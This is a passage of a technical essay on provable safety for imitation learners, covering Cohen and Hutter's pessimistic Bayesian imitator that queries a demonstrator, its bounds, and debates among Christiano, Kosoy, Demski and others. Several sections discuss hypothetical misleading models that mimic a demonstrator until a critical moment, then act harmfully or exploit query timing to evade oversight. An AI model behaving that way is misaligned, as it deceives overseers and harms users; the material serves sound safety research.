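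The imitator can also become certain of something false. Suppose the employee grants half of all refund requests at random, and the only two candidates grant 40% and 60%. With equal prior weights, their average is exactly right at first. Each grant then multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% candidate by 1.5, and each denial divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 requests, the odds typically favor one candidate by something like 10¹⁷ to 1, and chance determines which one. An imitator that queries the employee only when plausible candidates disagree would have stopped by then, even though its estimate of the refund rate would be wrong.

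The theorems of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the demonstrator's true policy has positive prior weight, and do not cover the case where it has zero weight. Including every computable policy among the candidates would make the assumption much more plausible, but no computer could calculate the resulting average over candidates.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is an attempt to relax the assumption itself. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set. One hypothesis might be that the employee grants between 40% and 60% of refund requests, in any pattern. This covers an employee who flips a fair coin, one whose habits drift and one who reacts to a hidden screen, as long as the rate stays in the range. The true distribution only has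 to lie within one of the sets, so a hypothesis can describe some of the employee's behavior and leave the rest unspecified.

A hypothesis that only gives a range for the demonstrator's probabilities supports a weaker conclusion. If the learner knows only that the refund rate lies between 40% and 60%, even its best guess of 50% may be off by 0.1 in total variation on each request. To bound the risk of a rare catastrophe, the hypothesis would have to state that the employee causes it less than, say, once in a billion runs, which the records could not confirm. The theory of such hypotheses has also mostly concerned agents that maximize a reward, and bounding how far an imitator strays from its demonstrator would need a different kind of theorem.

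## A Bayesian imitator that asks the demonstrator when uncertain

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an imitator whose environment never resets, so its mistakes can't be confined to training. It stays close to the demonstrator from its first step, as long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates it considers. When plausible candidates disagree, it lets the demonstrator choose the action, which happens less and less often. Cohen and colleagues present their theorems as the first for this setting, and the first that don't assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. The main theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event that is unlikely under the demonstrator. This bound goes to zero as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, but at realistic numbers it gives no information.

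### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of candidate policies for the employee. Each has a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. As before, w is the prior weight of the employee's true policy. The list could include every program that computes a policy in linear time, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. The time limit makes the imitator computable in principle, but such a list is too long for it to run in practice.

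At each step the imitator does the following.

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the employee acted. The imitator's own actions are no evidence about the employee, so they leave the weights unchanged.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and forms a *top set*. A candidate belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The developer picks α, between 0 and 1. A smaller α admits more candidates, but never more than 1/α of them.
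3. It gives each action a the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it:

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in\text{top set}}\pi(a\mid h).$$

4. If the candidates disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator queries, and the employee chooses the action.

The idea of taking the minimum comes from an earlier agent that Cohen and Hutter described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That agent maximized a reward, and enough pessimism about the world kept it, with high probability, from causing events that had never happened before. Because the imitator uses the minimum, if the true policy is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the employee would be. The guarantees of closeness all depend on this inequality.

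### One step with three candidates

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, the only possible actions are a refund and a voucher, and α is 0.1.

| Candidate | Posterior weight | Weight needed for the top set | Probability of refund | Probability of voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0 | 1 |

Candidate C is not in the top set, so the imitator takes each action with the lower of the probabilities that A and B give it. It grants a refund with probability 0.6, offers a voucher with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

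If A is the employee's true policy, the customer gets a refund with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 and a voucher with probability 0.13. A plain Bayesian imitator, which averages all three candidates, would offer a voucher with probability 0.22, compared with 0.1 for the employee.

The voucher is still 1.3 times as likely as it would be if the employee acted alone, because the imitator may offer one itself, with the employee's full probability of 0.1, or it may query the employee, who may then choose the voucher. In general, if the true policy is in the top set, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the employee acted alone.

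If the imitator queries and the employee grants a refund, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.81, 0.19 and 0. Candidate C gave a refund zero probability, so its weight stays at 0 from then on.

A smaller α would have made the imitator more cautious. At α = 0.01, C is in the top set, so the lowest probability of a refund is 0 and the imitator queries 90% of the time. The extra caution would matter if C were the true policy, because the employee would then never grant a refund, while the imitator with α = 0.1 would grant one in 60% of cases.

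### The five theorems

Let |A| be the number of possible actions and θ_t the query probability at step t. One large constant appears throughout:

$$S=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The first theorem limits the querying. An imitator that always queried would match the employee perfectly and save no work, so closeness means little without such a limit. On average over the imitator's runs,

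$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\le S.$$

The query probability must therefore fall toward zero, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would reach 2,000 after a million steps and 2 million after a trillion. Researchers dispute how many queries such an imitator needs.

The second theorem concerns the risk that the true policy drops out of the top set, as C did in the example. With probability at least

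$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w},$$

it stays in the top set at every step, forever. The remaining theorems apply only to runs in which this happens.

In those runs, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the employee's. If α is less than w, the third theorem gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_a|\pi_\alpha(a\mid h_t)-\pi^*(a\mid h_t)|\Big)^{3}\Big]\le\frac{S}{1-\alpha/w},$$

where π* is the employee's policy and the average is over those runs alone.

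The last two theorems compare whole histories, so they need the fairness assumption, which here applies to the employee as well as the environment. Neither the environment's responses nor the employee's choices may depend on the record of which steps were queries. Cohen and colleagues find it unclear what imitation would achieve without fairness.

Fairness is a stronger requirement here than for an imitator that works alone. Queries take time, and a customer who waits an hour for the employee to wake up may respond differently from one who gets the same reply at once. The employee also has to be consistent, but may answer isolated questions from a program more hastily than if they had handled the thread from the beginning. In both cases, behavior depends on the query record as well as the visible history.

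In a fair setting with α < w, the fourth theorem bounds the reverse KL between the two distributions over the first t steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t\le\frac{S^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\,t^{2/3}-\log\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\Big).$$

The average divergence per step goes to zero, but the total can keep growing, so the theorem doesn't show that two entire lifetimes remain hard to tell apart.

The fifth theorem, which Cohen and colleagues call Preserving Unlikeliness, is the main result for safety. Let p be the probability that the employee, acting the whole time, causes a bad event within t steps. Let q be the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge *and* the true policy never leaves the top set. Then

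$$q\;\le\;\frac{t^2S}{\Big(\log\frac{t^2S}{27p}-3\log\log\big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^{3}}.$$

For a fixed t, the bound goes to zero as p does for every event, but very slowly. When p is tiny, the bound is roughly t²S divided by the cube of log(1/p), so squaring p reduces the bound by a factor of only about eight. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper, Cohen points out that the limit is taken as events become less likely, not as time passes. For a fixed p, the bound gets worse as t increases.

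### Why the top candidates come to agree

The proof of the first theorem starts with the simpler case where the employee chooses every action, so every action is evidence. In this case, a predictor that averages over all candidates has a total squared error of at most log(1/w) over unlimited time. A predictor that always uses the most probable candidate can do much worse. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* bounds its total error by 1/w + log(1/w) and shows that this can't be improved by more than a constant factor. When w is 0.01, the two bounds are 4.6 and about 105. The second is larger because the leading candidate may make a mistake and be replaced by another, which then makes its own mistake.

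Cohen and colleagues extend the second result to an average over the n most probable candidates. The total squared error of this average is at most 6/w + 3 for every n.

They then go from averages to individual candidates. The average over the top n is a blend of the average over the top n − 1 and the nth candidate alone. If both averages are close to the truth, the nth candidate must be close too, unless its share of the blend is tiny. In the top set its share is at least α, so its error can exceed the errors of the averages by a factor of about 1/α, or 1/α² after squaring. The set has at most 1/α members, so their combined squared error is at most

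$$\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac1\alpha\cdot2\Big(\frac6w+3\Big)=\frac{1}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Candidates that are all close to the truth are also close to one another, so the probability left over after taking the minimum has to shrink. The squares of the leftover probabilities add up to at most |A| times the expression above, which is S.

But the real imitator learns about the employee only when it queries, which it does with probability θ. A disagreement of size θ therefore adds θ² to the sum only a fraction θ of the time, so its expected contribution is θ³ rather than θ².

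The second theorem has a separate, shorter proof, which uses the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight. This inverse starts at 1/w and may rise or fall when the employee acts, but it doesn't rise on average, because the employee's actions tend to favor the policy that generated them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If an investor bought at 1/w and planned to sell if the price ever reached 1/α, a chance greater than α/w of reaching it would give the investor a profit on average. That is impossible, so the chance is at most α/w. As long as the inverse weight stays below 1/α, the true policy has a weight above α and belongs to the top set. Bengio and colleagues also show that this bound on the inverse weight is tight.

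For the reverse KL, the factor of 1 + θ from the worked example means each step contributes at most log(1 + θ), which is at most θ. If the cubes of t query probabilities add up to S, the probabilities add up to at most t^(2/3)·S^(1/3), with equality when they are all the same. The exponent in the fourth theorem comes from this bound.

Multiplying the factors of 1 + θ over a run limits how much likelier the imitator makes any complete history. The difficulty for the fifth theorem is that S limits querying only on average. The runs that contain the bad event might be exactly the ones with an unusual amount of querying. If they have probability q, the average sum of cubes among them could be as large as S/q. The proof allows for this and arrives at

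$$q\,\exp\!\Big[-\Big(\frac{t^2S}{q}\Big)^{1/3}\Big]\le p.$$

Solving this for q gives the theorem.

### A travel agent with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator on a small invented problem, in which the demonstrator is a travel agent with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent sends colleagues four yes-or-no requirements: whether it should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and dishes worth photographing. For each client and requirement, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies.

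Each client knows which probabilities they want. A client quits when the recommendations so far favor some other set of probabilities by more than 100 to 1. A client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per 32,768-step run over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. Clients ask for a restaurant in three steps out of eight, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests by itself. If the candidates have equal prior weights, α/w is about 5 in a billion.

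The first theorem doesn't explain this success, because S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for these settings, while the cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768. A rough calculation explains the small number of queries much better. Each time the agent answers a request, the odds between the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 double or halve, and on average the odds in favor of the truth grow by a third of a doubling. Pushing a wrong candidate's weight below 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 46.5 doublings, or 140 answers. Three clients would therefore need about 420 answers, which is not far from the actual 487. By this reasoning, the number of queries grows with log(1/α), so lowering α to 10⁻²⁸ would roughly double it, while the theorem's bound would increase by a factor of 10⁴².

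Caution still adds queries in the example. At step 1,000 of one run, the imitator had nearly settled on one description of the second client. Under that description, the combination "no, yes, no, yes" had a probability of 2/9. Under another description, with about one four-millionth of the weight, the probability was 1/9, and the imitator used the lower number. Doing the same for the other combinations gives a query probability of 63% for that client's next request.

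The example favored the method because the agent's policy was on the list, the candidates differed by large steps, and one informative answer was evidence about four requirements at once. Twenty runs without a lost client show only that the loss rate is probably below 14% per run, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

Bengio and colleagues tested the same kind of top set as a way to block dangerous actions by an agent seeking reward. The agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose rewards it had to learn, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. A guardrail rejected an option if any model in the top set gave an explosion too high a probability. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little, while an α close to 1 meant that the guardrail seldom intervened and explosions were frequent.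 For large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that would explode half the time.

### What the bounds certify

The fifth theorem leaves out the runs in which the true policy drops out of the top set. Anything might happen in those, so the full probability of the bad event under the imitator is at most

$$q+\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

If there are two actions, with w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the added term is 10%, which is too high for a catastrophe. The constant S is 2 × 10⁹ × 2,412, or about 4.8 trillion. At 100,000 steps a day, the limit on querying would allow the email program to query at every step for about 130,000 years.

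To find out when the fifth theorem is informative, set q = 1 in the last inequality of its proof. The bound on q is below 1 only if

$$p<\exp\!\big[-(t^2S)^{1/3}\big].$$

For a single step (t = 1), the cube root of S is about 16,900. The employee's probability of causing the event must therefore be below e^(−16,900), or about 10^(−7,340), which is roughly the chance of correctly guessing 7,340 random digits. If the employee causes an event once in a billion times, the theorem does not rule out the imitator causing it with certainty.

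A smaller α reduces the failure term but makes the other requirement stricter, as the table shows for the same w and a single step.

| α | Failure term α/w | Employee's probability must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | e^(−16,900) |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | e^(−1,690,000) |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001% | e^(−1,690,000,000) |

Longer periods make it stricter still, since the exponent grows with t^(2/3) and is 100 times larger for 1,000 steps.

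Cohen and colleagues suggest that some initial training could help. If the employee handles the first N steps alone, the weights after those steps can serve as the new prior, and the true policy may have a large share of it. If that share is one half and α is 0.05, the failure term is again 10%, and the employee's probability must be below about 10⁻⁴³ for one step. That is a huge improvement, but the threshold is still far lower than anyone could verify for a person. Cohen writes in the post that the bounds could probably be much tighter.

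These bounds are certainly loose for short periods. On a single step, the factor of 1 + θ limits q to 2p, so if the employee's chance is one in a billion, the imitator's is at most two in a billion, plus the failure term. Over t steps, the same reasoning gives q ≤ 2^t·p. With the settings above, this elementary bound is tighter than the fifth theorem's for any period shorter than about 14 trillion steps. But it also quickly becomes useless, because for a p of one in a billion it exceeds 1 after 30 steps.

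The bound is much stronger when p is exactly 0. If the employee would never cause the event, the imitator won't cause it either while the true policy is in the top set, so the total probability that the imitator causes it is at most α/w for any number of steps. This follows directly from taking the minimum and involves none of the large constants.

For events that are merely rare, the company could limit the risk with a modification that the paper doesn't include. It could keep a running product of the 1 + θ factors and require a query whenever the next factor would push the product above 10. A step at which the imitator is certain to query adds no risk, because the employee's own policy then chooses the action, so the imitator would be at most ten times as likely as the employee to cause any event, apart from the failure term. The proof of the second theorem still works, since it doesn't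 depend on when the imitator queries. However, the imitator would query more often, and the first theorem would no longer limit the number of queries. In the travel agency, wrong candidates eventually leave the top set and the disagreement ends, but with candidates that differ only slightly from the truth, the company might have to keep asking for a very long time.

The developer still needs to know w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below it, but they give no general method for estimating it. If a developer believes that w is 0.01 and chooses α = 10⁻⁸, the failure term α/w should be one in a million. If w is really 10⁻⁹, because describing the employee's habits takes a longer program than expected, α/w is 10 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

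## How many questions are needed, and what if some models mislead on purpose?

The pessimistic Bayesian imitator is reliable only if α is well below w, the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. A long list of candidates makes w tiny, so the developer must set α even lower, which admits many wrong candidates to the top set, where any of them can trigger a query. The number of queries depends on how the wrong candidates behave. The most troublesome kind would predict the demonstrator perfectly until an important moment and then predict something harmful.

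### Candidates that fit until it matters

If the list contains every program up to some length, one of them is "do what the employee does, but forward the thread that arrives on March 3". This program fits all the February records. Such a program needs no goals, but alignment researchers worry more about programs that contain something like an agent with its own goals. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a model that simulates an alien civilization. The aliens realize they are in a simulation, predict well so that Bayesian updating favors them, and eventually turn on the user. Keeping such models from being selected is part of what researchers call *inner alignment*. Below, a *misleading* candidate is any candidate that fits the records and later predicts a harmful action the employee would not take, whatever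 the reason.

Cohen proposes querying the employee when plausible candidates disagree. As long as the true policy is in the top set, a candidate that is certain the employee would leak can only cause a query. The employee then handles the thread, and the candidate loses its weight because it predicted wrongly. Cohen points out that queries become rare but remain well timed, because wrong predictions trigger them.

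This fails if α is too large. Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion, imagined 10 billion equally weighted candidates, all but one of which would behave normally until the same moment and then kill the demonstrator. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 candidates and almost certainly excludes the true policy, so the imitator acts without asking. With α at 10⁻¹¹, all 10 billion are in the top set and the imitator asks. Holtman added that with the larger α, later queries would go unanswered, and the learner would conclude that the demonstrator's policy had been to get killed.

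### Christiano's example

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that this protection could require an impossible number of queries. In his example, there are N hypotheses and N high-stakes decisions, and the hypotheses disagree in a different way at each decision.

In an example with N = 4, four contracts arrive in turn, and signing or declining the wrong one would ruin the company. Candidate A predicts that the employee will sign only the first contract, B only the second, C only the third and D only the fourth. Each candidate has a weight of 1/4, and C is correct.

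1. On the first contract, A predicts a signature and the others predict a refusal. The imitator asks, the employee declines, and A is out.
2. On the second contract, B disagrees with C and D. The imitator asks, the employee declines, and B is out.
3. On the third contract, C predicts a signature and D a refusal. The imitator asks, the employee signs, and D is out.
4. Only C is left, so the imitator declines the fourth contract without asking.

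That makes three queries. It would also take three if D were correct, two if B were, and one if A were, for an average of 2.25. For large N the average is about N/2. Since w is 1/N, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano counted N queries. Cohen noted that earlier answers rule out some hypotheses, but agreed with the conclusion.

Each refusal eliminates only one candidate. If each answer eliminated half of them, 20 questions would be enough for a million candidates. A cleverer learner can't avoid eliminating candidates one at a time, because as long as two candidates disagree about a contract, either choice might be the ruinous one. Accepting a 1% chance of ruin would let the learner skip only 1% of the contracts.

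Christiano thinks w for a model of a human is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), in which case 1/w has about 30 trillion digits. Cohen's proven limit is even worse, because α has to be below w, which makes the constant S in the theorems more than 24|A|/w⁴, where |A| is the number of actions. For the four contracts, S exceeds 13,000.

### Few errors can still mean many queries

The contracts also show why a full Bayesian mixture has an error bound of log(1/w), while a predictor that follows the top candidate has one of about 1/w. Suppose a mixture averages all four candidates and sees what the employee does with each contract. It gives the employee's actual decisions probabilities of 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 1. These multiply to 1/4, so the total log loss is log 4, which equals log(1/w).

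If D is correct but A, B and C rank slightly higher, a predictor that follows the top-ranked candidate wrongly predicts a signature on each of the first three contracts. With N candidates, it can make N − 1 such errors.

The logarithmic bound offers limited reassurance, however, because nearly all the loss can come from one prediction. With a million candidates, the mixture's total loss is only 13.8 nats. If the employee signs contract number 500,000, the mixture gives that signature a probability of about two in a million, and that one prediction accounts for 13.1 of the 13.8 nats.

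In the comments on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one person argued that a predictor restricted to programs of limited length and running time would still have a total error no larger than the length of the best program in bits. Another replied that a program with goals could delay its harmful prediction indefinitely. The reply seems right for rare catastrophes. Giving the correct action a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of error, so a 1,000-bit limit permits about a hundred such errors.

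A candidate with a weight of one in a million barely changes the mixture's prediction, but it can cause a query if the learner must query whenever plausible candidates disagree. To keep the number of queries small, the learner therefore needs a safe way to ignore most disagreements.

### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to do this if the misleading candidates have a small total weight, at most ε. Her sketch assumes that there are two actions, 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator and candidates are deterministic. The true policy has a prior weight of at least δ, so the learner starts by discarding every candidate whose weight is below δ.

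At each step, let p₀ be the prior weight of the remaining candidates that predict 0, and p₁ the weight of those that predict 1. The learner then

- takes action 0 if p₁ = 0 or p₀ > p₁ + ε;
- takes action 1 if p₀ = 0 or p₁ > p₀ + ε;
- otherwise asks, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong action.

If one side leads by more than ε, removing all the misleading candidates could not change which side is ahead, so the learner does what it would have done without them.

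To count the queries, let p = p₀ + p₁. The learner asks only if the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier side weighs at most (p + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side, which leaves

$$p_{\text{new}}\le\frac{p+\varepsilon}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_{\text{new}}-\varepsilon\le\frac{p-\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Each query at least halves the amount by which p exceeds ε. Since p starts at 1 or less, it falls to 2ε after about log₂(1/ε) queries. From then on, every query still eliminates at least one candidate, and each weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ more queries are possible. The total is at most about

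$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

which Kosoy gives as log(1/ε) + ε/δ, ignoring constants. With δ at one in a million and ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 2,010 queries. If ε is only two in a million, it is about 23.

This is consistent with Christiano's example. In that example, all three wrong candidates lead to ruin, so ε is 3/4, δ is 1/4, and the algorithm also asks three times.

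The algorithm asks fewer questions because it tolerates some mistakes. Suppose a million candidates each predict a signature on a different contract, and ε is one in a thousand. The algorithm declines every contract without asking, including the one the employee would have signed. Kosoy assumes that such a mistake is harmless, because any predictor that uses only non-misleading candidates is supposed to be safe. She wanted a formal justification for this assumption. In another comment, she noted that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless candidate. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to describe, even if the program can use the demonstrator's policy.

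### What remains to be proved

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's argument establishes how many queries are needed for deterministic demonstrators. For random ones, he expected the number to grow with (ε/δ)², since a misleading candidate could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. A ratio of 1,000 would then require roughly a million queries. Cohen was less sure that the argument would extend to random demonstrators at all, because probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum.

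Christiano also asked what it would take to keep a catastrophe at most 1 + η times as likely as under the demonstrator, for some small η. He thought the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 1/η. Cohen doubted that fewer queries would be enough. He thought the approach could achieve such a bound but had not proved it.

Cohen expects far fewer queries in practice than in the worst case. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the wrong models that outweigh the truth would probably have predicted something different. As long as this continues, the number of queries grows only with log(1/w). Once only capable, deliberately misleading models remain as competitors, the true policy's share of the weight should be close to its weight relative to those models, which is far larger than 2^(−10¹⁴). Christiano replied that a theorem would need to include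 this step, since the method's safety would depend on it. Cohen agreed, but suspected that formalizing it might amount to writing the English argument in symbols and calling it an assumption.

Even a small number of queries can be spread over a very long time. Demski (2021) points out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a short program can run an enormously long computation before it deviates. Among programs up to a given length, no computable function of that length bounds how late the last deviation can come. A company therefore can't keep the imitator in a safe training environment until all the misleading candidates are gone.

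### When asking does harm

Kosoy's sketch also assumes that a query never makes a safe situation unsafe. Demski considers this the most serious problem with the approach, because misleading candidates can still determine when a query happens. They might trigger a query to a human driver in the middle of an emergency maneuver, or at a moment when the interruption itself has terrible consequences.

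Cohen answered that a candidate gets only one such chance before it loses its weight, and that choosing one step out of a million conveys only about 20 bits. If the human would crash the car when called on suddenly, the accurate candidates would also predict the crash, and the imitator would crash without asking. Cohen suggested alerting the human a few steps early, so that the recorded behavior comes from someone already paying attention. Demski still thought a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit the timing of queries as a channel. Christiano raised a related concern that many systems could fail together if all the safe ones stop to ask at the same moment.

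### How much weight misleading candidates have

The largest disagreement is about the size of ε/δ. This ratio depends on the prior, so more mathematics about queries cannot settle it. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At 1,000 queries a day, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take over 10²⁴ years.

Christiano reasons that a model of a person might take a trillion bits to specify, so it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective misleading one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Under a prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit, the misleading model would start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the intended one. Cohen objected that a single misleading model takes only one query to eliminate, however large its weight. Christiano answered that adding useless bits to the shorter program would produce around 2¹⁰⁰ different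 misleading programs, all simpler than the intended one.

Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is simpler than the misleading one. A misleading program has to compute both what the employee would do and when to deviate, so removing the second part should leave a shorter program. But the shortest program may not contain the intended model as a separate part. Christiano noted that it could generate a second program and run that. Similarly, Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that in an awkward programming language, the shortest way to write a complicated program may be to build an interpreter for a better language, which loses any security properties of the original language. Demski adds that a short piece of inserted code might turn any hypothesis into a misleading one, which would keep the two kinds close in length.

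They also disagreed about whether the harmful predictions would come at different times. Cohen expected many to fall at the same few important moments, where one query could eliminate a whole group of misleading models. Christiano thought a capable misleading model would deviate only when a query was unlikely. Cohen replied that the deviation itself triggers a query, so changing its timing would not prevent one while the true policy is in the top set.

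Kosoy suggested changing the prior. A program that predicts the employee by simulating physics also has to specify where in the simulated universe the data come from. Wyeth explains how a misleading program might do this in fewer bits. It could describe a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate other worlds to influence them. These inhabitants would be interested only in places where someone makes decisions, so the program would have fewer locations to distinguish. Kosoy's prior still favors short programs for the physics, but a large random machine with finitely many states supplies the rule that extracts the data. Every hypothesis then has ample room for a complicated rule, so the misleading program loses its advantage.

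Christiano worried that any other flaw in the prior would leave a gap to exploit. Kosoy thought that most flaws would affect ε and δ in similar ways. She also argued at first that a very large ε/δ would mean we are probably already living in a malign simulation, but she later withdrew this argument.

The disagreement continued in 2025. Wyeth, who had been skeptical of Christiano's argument, came to accept part of it. He agreed that the standard universal prior, which favors short programs, doesn't account for the predictor itself running on a computer inside the world, and that this may let misleading programs influence its predictions. For this to happen, though, the simulating universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guessed that the prior is probably not malign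 in practice. Cohen and Hutter went further, listing Christiano's argument among six arguments for extinction risk from imitation learning that they consider mistaken.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Wyeth nevertheless suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is unsafe by default. Predicting the probabilities of a person's actions can be harder than acting as that person would, so training might favor something more capable than a simulation of the person. To make prediction much easier, Wyeth suggests giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity, then using increasingly outdated recordings as training continues. In Kosoy's terms, the hope is that this would raise δ by more than ε.

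## Other guarantees for deferring or stopping

The dispute over misleading candidates depends on properties of a prior that nobody can measure. Two other approaches need no prior. In one, the learner asks the demonstrator whenever a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. In the other, it stops when policies that fit the records equally well would act differently.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

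Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define v_t(x, a) as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the learner takes action a in situation x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all H steps is the product of these chances. A learner with a 0.999999 chance at each of a million steps therefore has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

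The demonstrator, whom they call a mentor, has a fixed policy π* with one action for each situation. The learner's extra risk is

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{H}v_t\big(x_t,\pi^*(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{H}v_t(x_t,a_t).$$

Plaut and colleagues want both R and the share of steps on which the learner queries the demonstrator to approach zero as H grows. The learner never observes v, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its only information is what the demonstrator does when asked.

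To learn about one situation from another, it needs an assumption that they call *local generalization*:

$$\big|v_t(x,\pi^*(x))-v_t(x,\pi^*(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In words, if the learner copies what the demonstrator did in a similar situation x′, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, a learner that asks at a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval has 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each decides which action is safe there. The wrong action's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of a section to one in 20,000 in the middle, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. If the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it asks nothing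 in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong there about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000. Its probability of avoiding a catastrophe is therefore about one in 77,000, while the demonstrator is certain to avoid one.

The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that the learner could choose wrongly at every step and still survive with probability 78%. But if questions become an ever smaller share of the steps, there is always a number in between that makes R approach 1. Plaut and colleagues prove this even for a learner that knows L and all the situations in advance.

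The construction needs policies that can switch between the two actions arbitrarily often. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that π* belongs to a known, simpler class. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension* d, which means that a learner told the right action after every guess can make at most d mistakes, whatever situations it meets. A finite *VC dimension*, a weaker limit on how varied the policies' choices can be, is also enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region.

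Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. At each step it does the following.

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the demonstrator and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action this policy would take.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the demonstrator took that same action. If even this situation is too far away, it asks again. Otherwise it acts.

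The weights make mistakes infrequent, and the similarity check keeps the harm from each one small. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the extra risk over H steps is of order H^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order H^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the class and on the range of situations. For a billion steps and n = 1, these rates give an extra risk of about 0.001 and 32 million queries. For n = 10, they give 0.37 and 610 million, and the share of steps that need a query would not fall to 1% until about 10⁸⁴ steps. A useful description of an email would probably need far more than ten dimensions.

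Similarity also changes what limits N in Christiano's example of N ruinous contracts. Local generalization requires two contracts to be at least 1/L apart if copying the demonstrator's answer from one to the other would mean certain ruin. The number of such contracts is then limited by how many fit into the space of situations at that spacing, rather than by how many candidate policies someone can write down.

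But the assumption is demanding. The distance measure has to put two emails far apart even if their addresses differ by only one letter, because one may go to a client and the other to a fraudster. Most measures would treat them as similar. The learner also needs exact distances to earlier situations, though it doesn't need to know L or the full description of each situation. Plaut and colleagues also show that some such assumption is necessary. If any departure from the demonstrator's action could be fatal, even a class with finite VC dimension would not be safe to learn.

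They avoid Bayesian inference partly because posteriors are hard to compute, but their own algorithm is no easier to run. With n = 1, a billion steps and a VC dimension of 10, the list could contain about 10⁷⁶ policies.

Because the learner never observes v, the guarantee covers every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. However, R is a difference between probabilities, so it has the same weakness as total variation when the demonstrator almost never fails.

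### Mistakes with lasting effects

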